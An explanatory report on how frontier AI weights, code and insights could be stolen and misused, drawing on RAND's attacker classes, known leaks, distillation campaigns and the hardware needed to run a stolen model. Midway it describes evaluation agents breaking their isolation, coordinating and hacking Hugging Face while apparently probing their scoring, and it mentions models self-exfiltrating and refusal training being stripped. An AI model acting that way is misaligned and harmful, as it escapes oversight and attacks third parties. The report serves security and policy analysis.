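# Theft of advanced AI systems and their use by groups with different values: how it could lead to catastrophe, and what security would prevent it

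## What can be stolen, and the argument in outline

The theft of an advanced AI system is the unauthorised copying of the files, programs or know-how that make the system work. Firms have always guarded such things against competitors, but this report concerns a less familiar loss, that of the developer's ability to hold a system back. A developer might do this because it found a fault in testing or because it does not trust its plan for using the system. After a theft, the recipient, meaning whoever ends up running the stolen copy (possibly someone other than the thief), decides whether to use it. The recipient may want different things from the developer, know less about the fault, or fear a rival more than an accident.

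A stolen system could be used to cause harm deliberately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The harm could also be unintended, if the recipient runs the system for an ordinary or even a good purpose and a fault in the system causes the damage.

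### Weights, code and insights

Today's frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. What the network does depends on the numbers it multiplies by. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little, over enormous quantities of text and other data, to improve the outputs. The finished numbers are the model's weights.

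*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting a model's weights because they are the product of everything costly that went into it: computing, data and refinements of method. The report cites reported training costs for two 2023 models, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes of storage.

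A recipient of the file avoids those costs. According to RAND, they need only two other things, which are computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The recipient can also train the model further to change how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, likewise notes that anyone with the published file can reuse, modify or adapt the model.

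A developer's source code includes programs that train models, run them for customers, test them and restrict them. A recipient who has only the training code has a detailed recipe but must still gather the data and pay for the training run. Other code expands what a finished model can do. One example is the harness, which Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes as ordinary code around a model that determines when and how the model is used and controls its access to tools such as a browser or a command line. A harness lets a model that would otherwise only produce text buy things and run programs. A recipient who has the weights but not the original harness can write another, though perhaps a worse one.

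Customers normally get neither weights nor code. They send requests over the internet and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it offered outsiders its best models by API so that "the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled".

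The same arrangement keeps in place the safeguards that limit what a model will do and for whom. They include training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and rules about who gets access. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The rest depends on the developer's code and staff, so a stolen copy runs without it. This is why RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for someone with the weights to abuse a model without restrictions or monitoring.

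Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts them by when developers use them. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Some improve a model after its main training, often cheaply. Others make a finished model faster or get better answers out of it. Through such improvements, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023.

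A stolen weights file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. A stolen insight helps the thief build later systems, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to act on it (others might sell it on). Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

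Code falls between weights and insights, and the three categories overlap. A training recipe can exist at once as tens of thousands of lines of code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories. Someone who has the weights can also infer some of the techniques used to produce them. Stolen weights can be used sooner than stolen insights, because the recipient runs the same system that the developer held back. A recipient of stolen insights has to train a new system, and nobody has yet looked for that system's faults.

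### The five links

The argument from theft to catastrophe has five links, and each raises a question of its own.

1. **The developer holds back a flawed system.** The flaw that matters most is poor alignment, alignment being how far an AI system pursues what its operators intend. Does the developer know about the flaw, and act on it? If it has missed the flaw it will run the system itself, and a theft adds much less to the danger.
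2. **Someone steals the system.** Which attackers could get past which defences? RAND grades both on five-step scales.
3. **The recipient can run it.** How many chips, how much power and how much skill does that take, and who has them?
4. **The recipient judges it good enough to run.** Why would one group go ahead where another, with more experience of the same system, stopped?
5. **The result is catastrophic, and nobody can undo it.** By what steps does a program on somebody's servers come to do harm on that scale, and why could nobody switch it off or call the copies back?

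All five links have to hold. If each has a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance of catastrophe from a given system is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how someone can doubt every step and still have a reason to spend money on security. The odds also vary between systems. A more capable system is more worth stealing, more tempting to run and more harmful when it goes wrong, so the uneventful leak of a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one.

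The harm from a theft also depends on how soon the recipient would have built a similar system anyway. If the recipient was a month away, the theft brings the danger forward by a month, but if it was three years away, the developer loses three years in which it might have repaired the fault.

Theft could lead to catastrophe even if the stolen system has no flaw, because alignment is a relation between a system and its operators, and theft changes who the operators are. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* has a separate category for AI that is well aligned with malevolent people and serves them as a weapon. The developer's success at alignment makes a system more attractive to such people. Before the theft, the developer's control over access, and the safeguards that went with it, kept them from using the system.

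Three related cases fall outside the chain. In distillation, someone trains a new model on another model's answers, which copies much of the behaviour without copying the weights. In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. When a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, there is no human thief, although the escape might lead to some of the same outcomes.

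### Two kinds of flawed plan

A developer may also hold back because a plan is flawed, and "plan" can mean two things.

The operators of an AI system can plan how to use and restrain it, deciding which jobs it will do, how much computing power and freedom it gets, who monitors it and when they will shut it down. A developer might think a system is dangerous in general but acceptable for one narrow job under close monitoring. If trials then show that the monitors miss things, the developer should wait. Someone who copies the weights gets neither the plan nor the people who learned where it fails, so they have to make a new plan while knowing less than the developer did.

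It can also mean a plan that the system proposes and people approve. Turchin and Denkenberger retell an example from the 1960s by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. An oracle AI, which only gives advice, recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. The two products activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. People had given the oracle the goal of stopping population growth, and it searched for the best solution without any malevolent intent.

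Shutting the oracle in a sealed room would not have helped, because it only ever produced advice. A reviewer who is suspicious of the advice does help. But even if the developer's reviewers spot the catch and shelve the plan, someone who puts the same question to a stolen copy may get much the same answer, and without the reviewers' notes the plan looks like a toothpaste and a baldness cure. The plan could also leak by itself. It might be a few pages long, and someone who has those pages needs no weights or chips to carry it out.

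### An early statement, from 2017

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) set out most of this chain early and bluntly. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote the document in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published it on 30 May 2022, lightly edited, after several attempts at a revision had failed to satisfy its staff. It therefore reads like a private memo and states most of its claims without arguing for them.

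Two of his six requirements concern secrecy. "Closure" is an organisation's ability to keep its research from getting out by default. "Opsec", short for operational security, has to be good enough to prevent the "proliferation of code", or of any information that would let someone recreate the code within about a year. He considered opsec adequate if major governments could not steal the project's property unnoticed without an unusual effort. He wanted vetted staff, guards, and a server room with no connection to outside networks.

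The strictness comes from Yudkowsky's forecast that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI it could not yet align even for the minimal task of preventing anyone else from destroying the world. During that time, he expected, anybody with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause that disaster immediately. If several states got the code, he thought, at least one would misjudge the danger, and each would fear the others. He also thought a leak of the key ideas alone would let someone build, with a tenth of the labour, an AGI that nobody could align. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the year or the tenth, and both are best read as guesses.

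The central worry also applies to a file of weights, because it requires only a period when the developer has a system it does not trust and other people could run that system with fewer restraints. His definition of a project's property expressly included a running AGI, so it readily covers weights. The remark about leaked ideas anticipates what RAND now says about insights.

The picture of the system is more out of date. MIRI's published strategy of 2017 called for developers who could explain what every part of an AGI's computation was doing, much as security engineers can explain why a well-made program has no hidden holes. A system like that consists more or less entirely of its code. The abilities of current systems are in their weights, so a recipient who gets only the code would still have to pay a lot for training. Current systems also have no simple control that a recipient could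 turn up to make them more capable. A recipient can give a stolen model more computing power, more tools and further training, but the theft itself does not make the model more capable.

Another difference makes the argument stronger than it was in 2017. Developers learn about a current model's faults largely by testing it, so what they learn is in test records and staff members' memories, and someone who copies only the weights gets no warning of the faults. A further difference weakens the argument, because a file of several terabytes is much harder to steal unnoticed than a program would be. RAND counts the file's size as a help to the defender.

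The idea of keeping models in a sealed server room has held up worst. Developers earn their money by answering requests from the internet, and RAND assumes that this limits how far a company can isolate its models. The models a developer sells have to run on computers reachable from the internet. It could still keep an unreleased model on separate machines, but it would earn nothing from that model.

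## How theft happens, and what has been stolen so far

A sealed server room protects an unreleased model better against some attackers than against others. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
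| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers | Lone professionals; able groups on a minor job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the organisation | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, rich terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
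| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

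The class describes an operation, so one attacker can appear in several rows. A skilled criminal group's operation is OC2 when the group looks for easy victims and OC3 when it spends months on one company. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company with a valuable model doesn't have to be a state's highest priority to be targeted by one.

A lack of money is unlikely to stop a state from stealing an AI system. North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million each. It could pay for more than that if it already has the tools, because reusing them costs much less than developing them.

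Insiders are hard to place on RAND's scale because a disgruntled researcher has no team and little money, but may already have authorised access to the systems that matter. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, although the measures differ.

### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that an attacker might use to get closer to a model's weights. Each method is a single step, and a real theft would probably combine several. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, usually against targets unrelated to AI.

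**Running unauthorised code** (four routes) means using a flaw in the victim's software to run the attacker's program on the victim's computers. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise look for flaws that the vendor has fixed but the victim has not patched. Flaws that the vendor doesn't know about, called zero-days, sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest costs ten times an OC1 budget, and the most expensive costs more than an OC3 budget. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days.

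States can also get zero-days in bulk. Chinese law requires people who find a flaw to report it to the government before telling the product's maker. RAND thinks the quantity matters a great deal, because layered defences that would stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with 50.

**Compromising existing credentials** (four routes) means obtaining a legitimate user's password or key. RAND says that even amateurs can run mass phishing, which tricks people into handing over their credentials. It found a phishing service on sale for $400 a month that could defeat common two-step logins. The hacking group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, used tricks of this kind to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and others.

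An attacker can instead attack the system that checks credentials. RAND calls this **undermining the access control system** and lists four routes. In 2011 somebody broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The intruder produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Software bugs in access systems are fairly common, but RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the underlying encryption.

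**Bypassing the primary security system** (three routes) means exploiting something the security team has overlooked. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave access to more than its creator intended. At an AI company, the overlooked data could be a copy of the model's weights, which is as useful to a thief as the guarded one. Training leaves intermediate copies behind, and researchers may make extra copies that they mean to delete. Attackers can also use a neglected way of logging in, such as the procedure for a lost password. RAND thinks an attacker who searches patiently could exploit such a login fairly easily if the company has left it weak.

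The **AI-specific** category (five routes) covers weaknesses in the software and chips that run models, and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrix, one component of a model's weights, from several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The category also includes distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers.

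**Nontrivial access to data or networks** (three routes) includes eavesdropping, reading secrets from a machine's electricity use or noise, and reaching computers with no connection to outside networks. The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malware, spanning 15 years, that used USB devices to reach such computers, and suspected that a state was behind each one. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communications with the outside occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks meant to be isolated. Such leaks also matter for proposals to contain an untrusted model by isolating it. A leaked signal probably carries data too slowly to transmit the weights themselves, but it could transmit the key that decrypts them.

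**Unauthorised physical access** covers seven routes, from picking up a discarded hard drive to a military takeover. Burglars in Chicago overpowered a data centre's guard and stole server equipment in the site's fourth break-in in two years. RAND notes that a capable attacker can avoid most of the risk by hiring local criminals anonymously. Only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could seize a facility by force, as soldiers seized data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

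A **supply chain attack** (three routes) reaches the victim through something it buys or downloads. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, describes the best-known example in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A group that investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service corrupted the update mechanism of SolarWinds, a software supplier. About 18,000 organisations installed the bad update. The attackers chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO, and directed each of those intrusions by hand. They had access for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

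SolarWinds was a state operation, but attackers of every class could compromise software supply chains, according to experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about 44 routes to algorithmic insights. The experts rated hardware tampering as much harder for OC1 and OC2, the two least capable classes, because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

**Human intelligence** (five routes) covers bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants, pressure on the organisation itself, and access that the organisation has approved. The case of Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, is a precedent from inside an AI company and is discussed below. Experts in the 2026 study rated human routes to insights as highly feasible for every class of attacker. That rating may not fully apply to weights, which run to several terabytes and can't be leaked in a careless conversation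 as an insight can. A bribed engineer with the right permissions could still save an attacker most of the technical work.

### How RAND judged who could use them

RAND scores the feasibility of each route for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, where 1 means low feasibility and anything higher counts as feasible. The scores reflect consultations with 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six people who worked on security for government, six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

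The experts gave estimates, reviewed and objected to RAND's draft scores over several rounds, and then argued in person at workshops. Most commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or in words, so the result is a rounded summary of opinion rather than a strict average. RAND set aside opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a route was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

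Eight of the 38 routes were rated infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so some methods are available only to states, though apparently most are not. The experts agreed that insiders were a major risk. They agreed less about strong attackers than about weak ones, and less about spies, break-ins, supply chains and leaked signals than about ordinary hacking. States keep their methods secret, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most to a developer with a dangerous model.

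A score describes a single operation by the most suitable attacker in the class against a hypothetical average technology company with only the security that everyone has. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. For these reasons, a score is not the chance of losing the weights.

The chance that a theft succeeds depends on how many steps it requires and how many attackers try. If a theft needs four steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each, the whole operation succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. If a well-guarded company holds each attacker's chance of complete success down to 20 per cent, and five attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, because every attacker can exploit the same weakness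 in a company's security. But defenders still have to consider how many attackers are trying.

### Attackers with AI

RAND's 2024 scale classifies operations partly by the number of people involved. If software can do some of the work of skilled hackers, a small group can mount an operation that used to need a large one. RAND's definitions include operations "comparable to" those of ten or 100 people, so a lone hacker whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals may belong closer to OC3 than to OC2.

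The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The best result by any model was 3 complete attacks in 10 runs in April 2026 and 6 in 10 in May, a difference that chance could explain with so few runs. It is more significant that a model finished at all, because it had to carry out a long attack without a person to help when a step failed. But the network had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model would have gone unnoticed in a well-guarded company.

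In July 2026, an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's agents accidentally became a test against a real company, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

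The number of agents matters, even though 700 agents are not equivalent to 700 experienced hackers. On RAND's scale, only a well-resourced institution can assemble a coordinated team of 100, and here a team of software agents assembled itself. Hugging Face was also a live company with its own security, unlike the British test network. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper from autumn 2026, reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have hacked outside systems, and that Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour.

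Those agents belonged to large developers. A thief would need their own model, and open-weight models are increasingly capable enough. In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China describe an American developer's test of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to the developer, the model could build complete software exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing. That is within an OC2 budget, and only one person has to pay it, because they can then share the altered copy with everyone else.

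As an example of the likely result, the same report describes how somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over several days in late September and early October 2026. According to press accounts cited by the committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool built in China and powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Banks are not AI laboratories, but they are experienced at protecting money from criminals.

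AI helps attackers most with finding software flaws, stolen credentials and forgotten entry points, where patient searching counts for a lot. It cannot supply everything in the right-hand half of the table, such as a state's legal cover, its taps on communication cables or a sympathetic employee inside the target company. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, if they have the staff to fix them. AI is probably increasing the danger from OC2 and OC3 attackers faster than the danger from OC5 attackers, whose advantages never came only from skilled labour. A developer that prepared for criminals as they were in 2024 is therefore underprepared.

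### What people have taken

There are few publicly known cases of model weights getting out against the developer's wishes. RAND counted one, and "arguably two", involving a model among the most capable of its time. Both leaks began with people who already had the weights.

Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. He blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. In both cases the developer had handed over a copy and could not control what the holder did with it, so nobody had to break through the developer's defences. Neither company could get the files back once strangers had downloaded them.

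A theft of code and know-how has led to a criminal conviction. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, while he had undisclosed ties to Chinese technology companies. The US Department of Justice charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He took designs for the systems that train and run models, so whoever received them would still have had to build those systems. The case also shows that an insider with ordinary permissions can take a lot of confidential material, even from a highly experienced technology company.

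A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The public first learned of this in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing sources. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

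Distillation accounts for most of what has been taken, by volume. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has reported similar activity, and Alper writes that the two companies have identified many cases. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and false accounts to harvest answers. The committees' inquiry also drew on a September 2026 joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

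The committees go further and claim that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. This is harder to establish than the harvesting itself, which the companies can see in their own records. The number of exchanges shows how much text someone collected, but the resulting gain in skill depends on how they used it and how good their own methods were. The two committee chairmen also openly argue for an American alternative to Chinese models, so they have a reason to give a high estimate of how much copying contributed.

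Distillation can be a legitimate way to develop AI, and the China committee accepted this when it announced the inquiry, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The committee objected to the use of fraudulent accounts, proxies and other ways of getting around a company's access rules. It also worried that the copies might lack the originals' safety protections.

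The distillation campaigns are less of a threat to unreleased models than their size suggests, because distillation requires a model's answers and outsiders can't query a model that hasn't been released. To get an unreleased model's capabilities, an outsider has to obtain its weights, the code and insights behind it, or access to an authorized user's account.

### Little theft, or little detection

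Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. Alper reports that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity with a stolen advanced model, and that China could wipe out the American lead with a click. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

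Reuters notes in the same story that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. One explanation is that few have tried hard. Until recently, the best models may not have been worth an expensive operation, especially to an attacker who could download a nearly equal open-weight model for free or collect answers from a better one. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as new models overtake them, but Nevo points out in the interview with Rodriguez that the risk of misuse remains, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

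The other explanation is that thefts happen and outsiders never learn of them. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and has no reason to announce the theft if they plan to use the copy privately. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically remains unknown to others for five years after someone first finds it. Victims do not always disclose what happened either, as OpenAI's handling of the 2023 intrusion shows.

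The known cases support this second explanation because they all left visible traces. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came to light because somebody published the weights. Distillation leaves millions of requests in the developer's logs. An intelligence service that quietly stole weights would leave neither kind of trace, so the list of known cases would look much the same whether such thefts were common or rare.

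A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that no theft has happened, depending on how likely a given thief's activity is to become public. Suppose that states have stolen three frontier models, and that each theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now. The chance of hearing about none of them is 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the lack of reports would hardly count against the thefts having happened. If each had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be less than 1 per cent, and the lack of reports would be strong evidence that the thefts had not occurred.

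Criminals and activists tend to reveal a theft by demanding a ransom or by selling or publishing what they took. The lack of such episodes with closed frontier models is decent evidence that they have seldom succeeded. For OC4 and OC5, the chance of discovery is probably closer to the lower figure, so the lack of known thefts is very little evidence that none has occurred. A developer should not plan as if no state has taken a frontier model, though this doesn't mean that one has. Full answers to Khanna's letters would reveal attempts that the companies noticed and kept to themselves, but not thefts that they missed.

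## What a recipient needs in order to run a stolen system

A stolen copy of a model's weights is a large file that does nothing by itself. To run it, the recipient needs chips with enough memory, software that passes requests through the network, engineers who can get the chips and software working together, and electricity. The system also needs tools if it is to act rather than only answer questions.

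### From a file to a working copy

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, must read and multiply a large share of the weights. A hard drive is much too slow for this, so the weights have to be in the accelerators' memory. The minimum hardware therefore depends mainly on memory.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 GB, or 1 TB. According to NVIDIA's *DGX H200* specification, a server with eight H200 accelerators has 1,128 GB of total memory, or 141 GB per chip, so the file fits with 128 GB to spare.

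That is a tight fit, because the chips also need memory to keep track of each conversation, and longer conversations need more. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is almost exactly the size of the example. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a set-up guide for a free program that runs models, lists 16 chips, or two servers, as the minimum for conversations of about 128,000 tokens. A later version of the model stores its weights in about half a byte each, and vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* lists a single server for it.

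Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56 TB file. For each token, it uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called "experts". This saves computation but not memory, because different tokens need different experts and all of them have to stay loaded (AMD, 2026). AMD, a chipmaker, ran the model on one server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have about 309 GB of memory each. One copy takes up more servers if the chips have less memory, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s.

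| Model | Number of weights | Storage per weight | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1 trillion | About one byte | 16 H200s (two servers) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | About half a byte | 8 H200s (one server) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Mostly about half a byte | 8 MI355Xs (one server) or 32 H200s (four servers) |

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, so a stolen frontier model might need more hardware than this. But the recipient can rent it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts the retail price of an H200 at $2.05 an hour, or about $16 an hour for one server and $144,000 for a year. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), from the chip rental company Hyperstack, describes running K3 on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour, a day after Moonshot published the weights. At that price, $10,000 (the whole budget of an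 OC2 operation) pays for more than six days.

Electricity is not much of an obstacle at this scale. A server with eight H200s draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. Using SemiAnalysis's figure for total power per chip, 32 H200s need about 44 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Looking for unusual power use is therefore unlikely to uncover a stolen model.

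### Software, skill and tools

Programs for running models, such as vLLM, are free, but they need code for the model's architecture. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the architecture, and chipmakers often prepare for the release. A thief doesn't get this help, but may have the original serving program if they also took the developer's source code. Otherwise, they have to write the missing parts.

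The weights file itself can greatly help a recipient run the model. AMD used labels in K3's weights file, covering 497,220 separate blocks of numbers, to plan how to divide the model among its chips. Such labels give each block's name and dimensions, but not everything about how the blocks work together. If an engineer gets a detail wrong, the model may produce nonsense or work slightly worse than it should.

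The second result is harder to notice. *How far behind are open models* discusses the possibility that even commercial hosts run open-weight models badly enough to lower their test scores. Someone who has stolen a released model can compare its answers with those from the developer's public service. If the model is unreleased, the recipient can't make that comparison and may be unable to tell a mistake in their set-up from a fault in the model.

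Running a large model takes skilled engineering, but the instructions are public. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, has chapters on dividing the model among chips, managing conversation memory, scheduling requests and measuring performance. A few engineers with experience of large open-weight models could probably get one copy of a stolen model running within weeks, though nobody has published a test of this.

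They would then need a harness to give the model its tools, and small incompatibilities also matter here. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* warns that the model occasionally writes its requests for tools in a format that its own software does not expect, and advises users to check each request and retry. The recipient of a stolen model would have to discover such problems alone. A poor harness could also make the system look less capable than it is, and fixing the harness later could suddenly increase what the system can do.

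### One server or thousands

One copy of the weights can handle many conversations at once, because the chips process them together. AMD's set-up for K3 allowed up to 64 simultaneous requests of up to about 16,000 tokens each. An agent that works for days needs a much longer record. On AMD's figures, the memory left after loading the weights would hold about six conversations of a million tokens each. One server can therefore run between about six and several dozen agents, depending on the length of their records.

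The OpenAI evaluation that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents, which would need 19 to 200 such servers. A large laboratory running, say, 20,000 agents would need about 300 to 3,300 servers. If each chip used as much power as an H200, they would draw 3 to 37 megawatts in total. An operation of that size needs a data centre, a large grid connection and permanent staff.

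A few dozen agents are enough to attack a chosen company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the simulated network attack described earlier would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the price of one long attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85. One server could also help a small group design a weapon, which might take only a few good answers. But it could not monitor a whole population's messages, serve millions of customers or do the work of a leading AI laboratory.

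LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment between these extremes, on 128 H200s. At the retail price, that many chips would cost about $2.3 million a year, which a medium-sized company or a rich criminal group could afford.

### What happens to the safeguards

A stolen copy keeps only one of the developer's safeguards, refusal training, which further training can remove. AISI considers this safeguard "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

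Nobody has published such measurements for a stolen closed model. The nearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose users all have the model file, as a thief would. AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards hardly interfered. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 together with AISI and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build software exploits or attack networks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions that do not refuse requests. Many are presumably variants of the same few models.

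The developers of these models may have put less work into refusals than a closed American developer would, so someone who stole a closed American model might have more refusal behavior to remove. But CAISI and AISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. A stolen copy would behave more like the version they tested than the one customers use.

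A developer that keeps its model's weights private can strengthen the safeguards as people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either for a stolen copy. If the developer withheld a system because of a fault and later fixes it, the stolen copy still has the fault. Removing a model's refusals does not fix poor alignment, because a model that accepts every request may still pursue something its operators did not intend.

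### Who would want the weights

Selling access, the most obvious motive for theft, would rarely be profitable. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, that a thief could not compete with the developer on price. A state such as Russia has too few chips and would pay more to produce each answer. If the model was not yet on sale, the thief would briefly be the only seller, but Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing it at a lower price. Selling access publicly would also expose the theft, because a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

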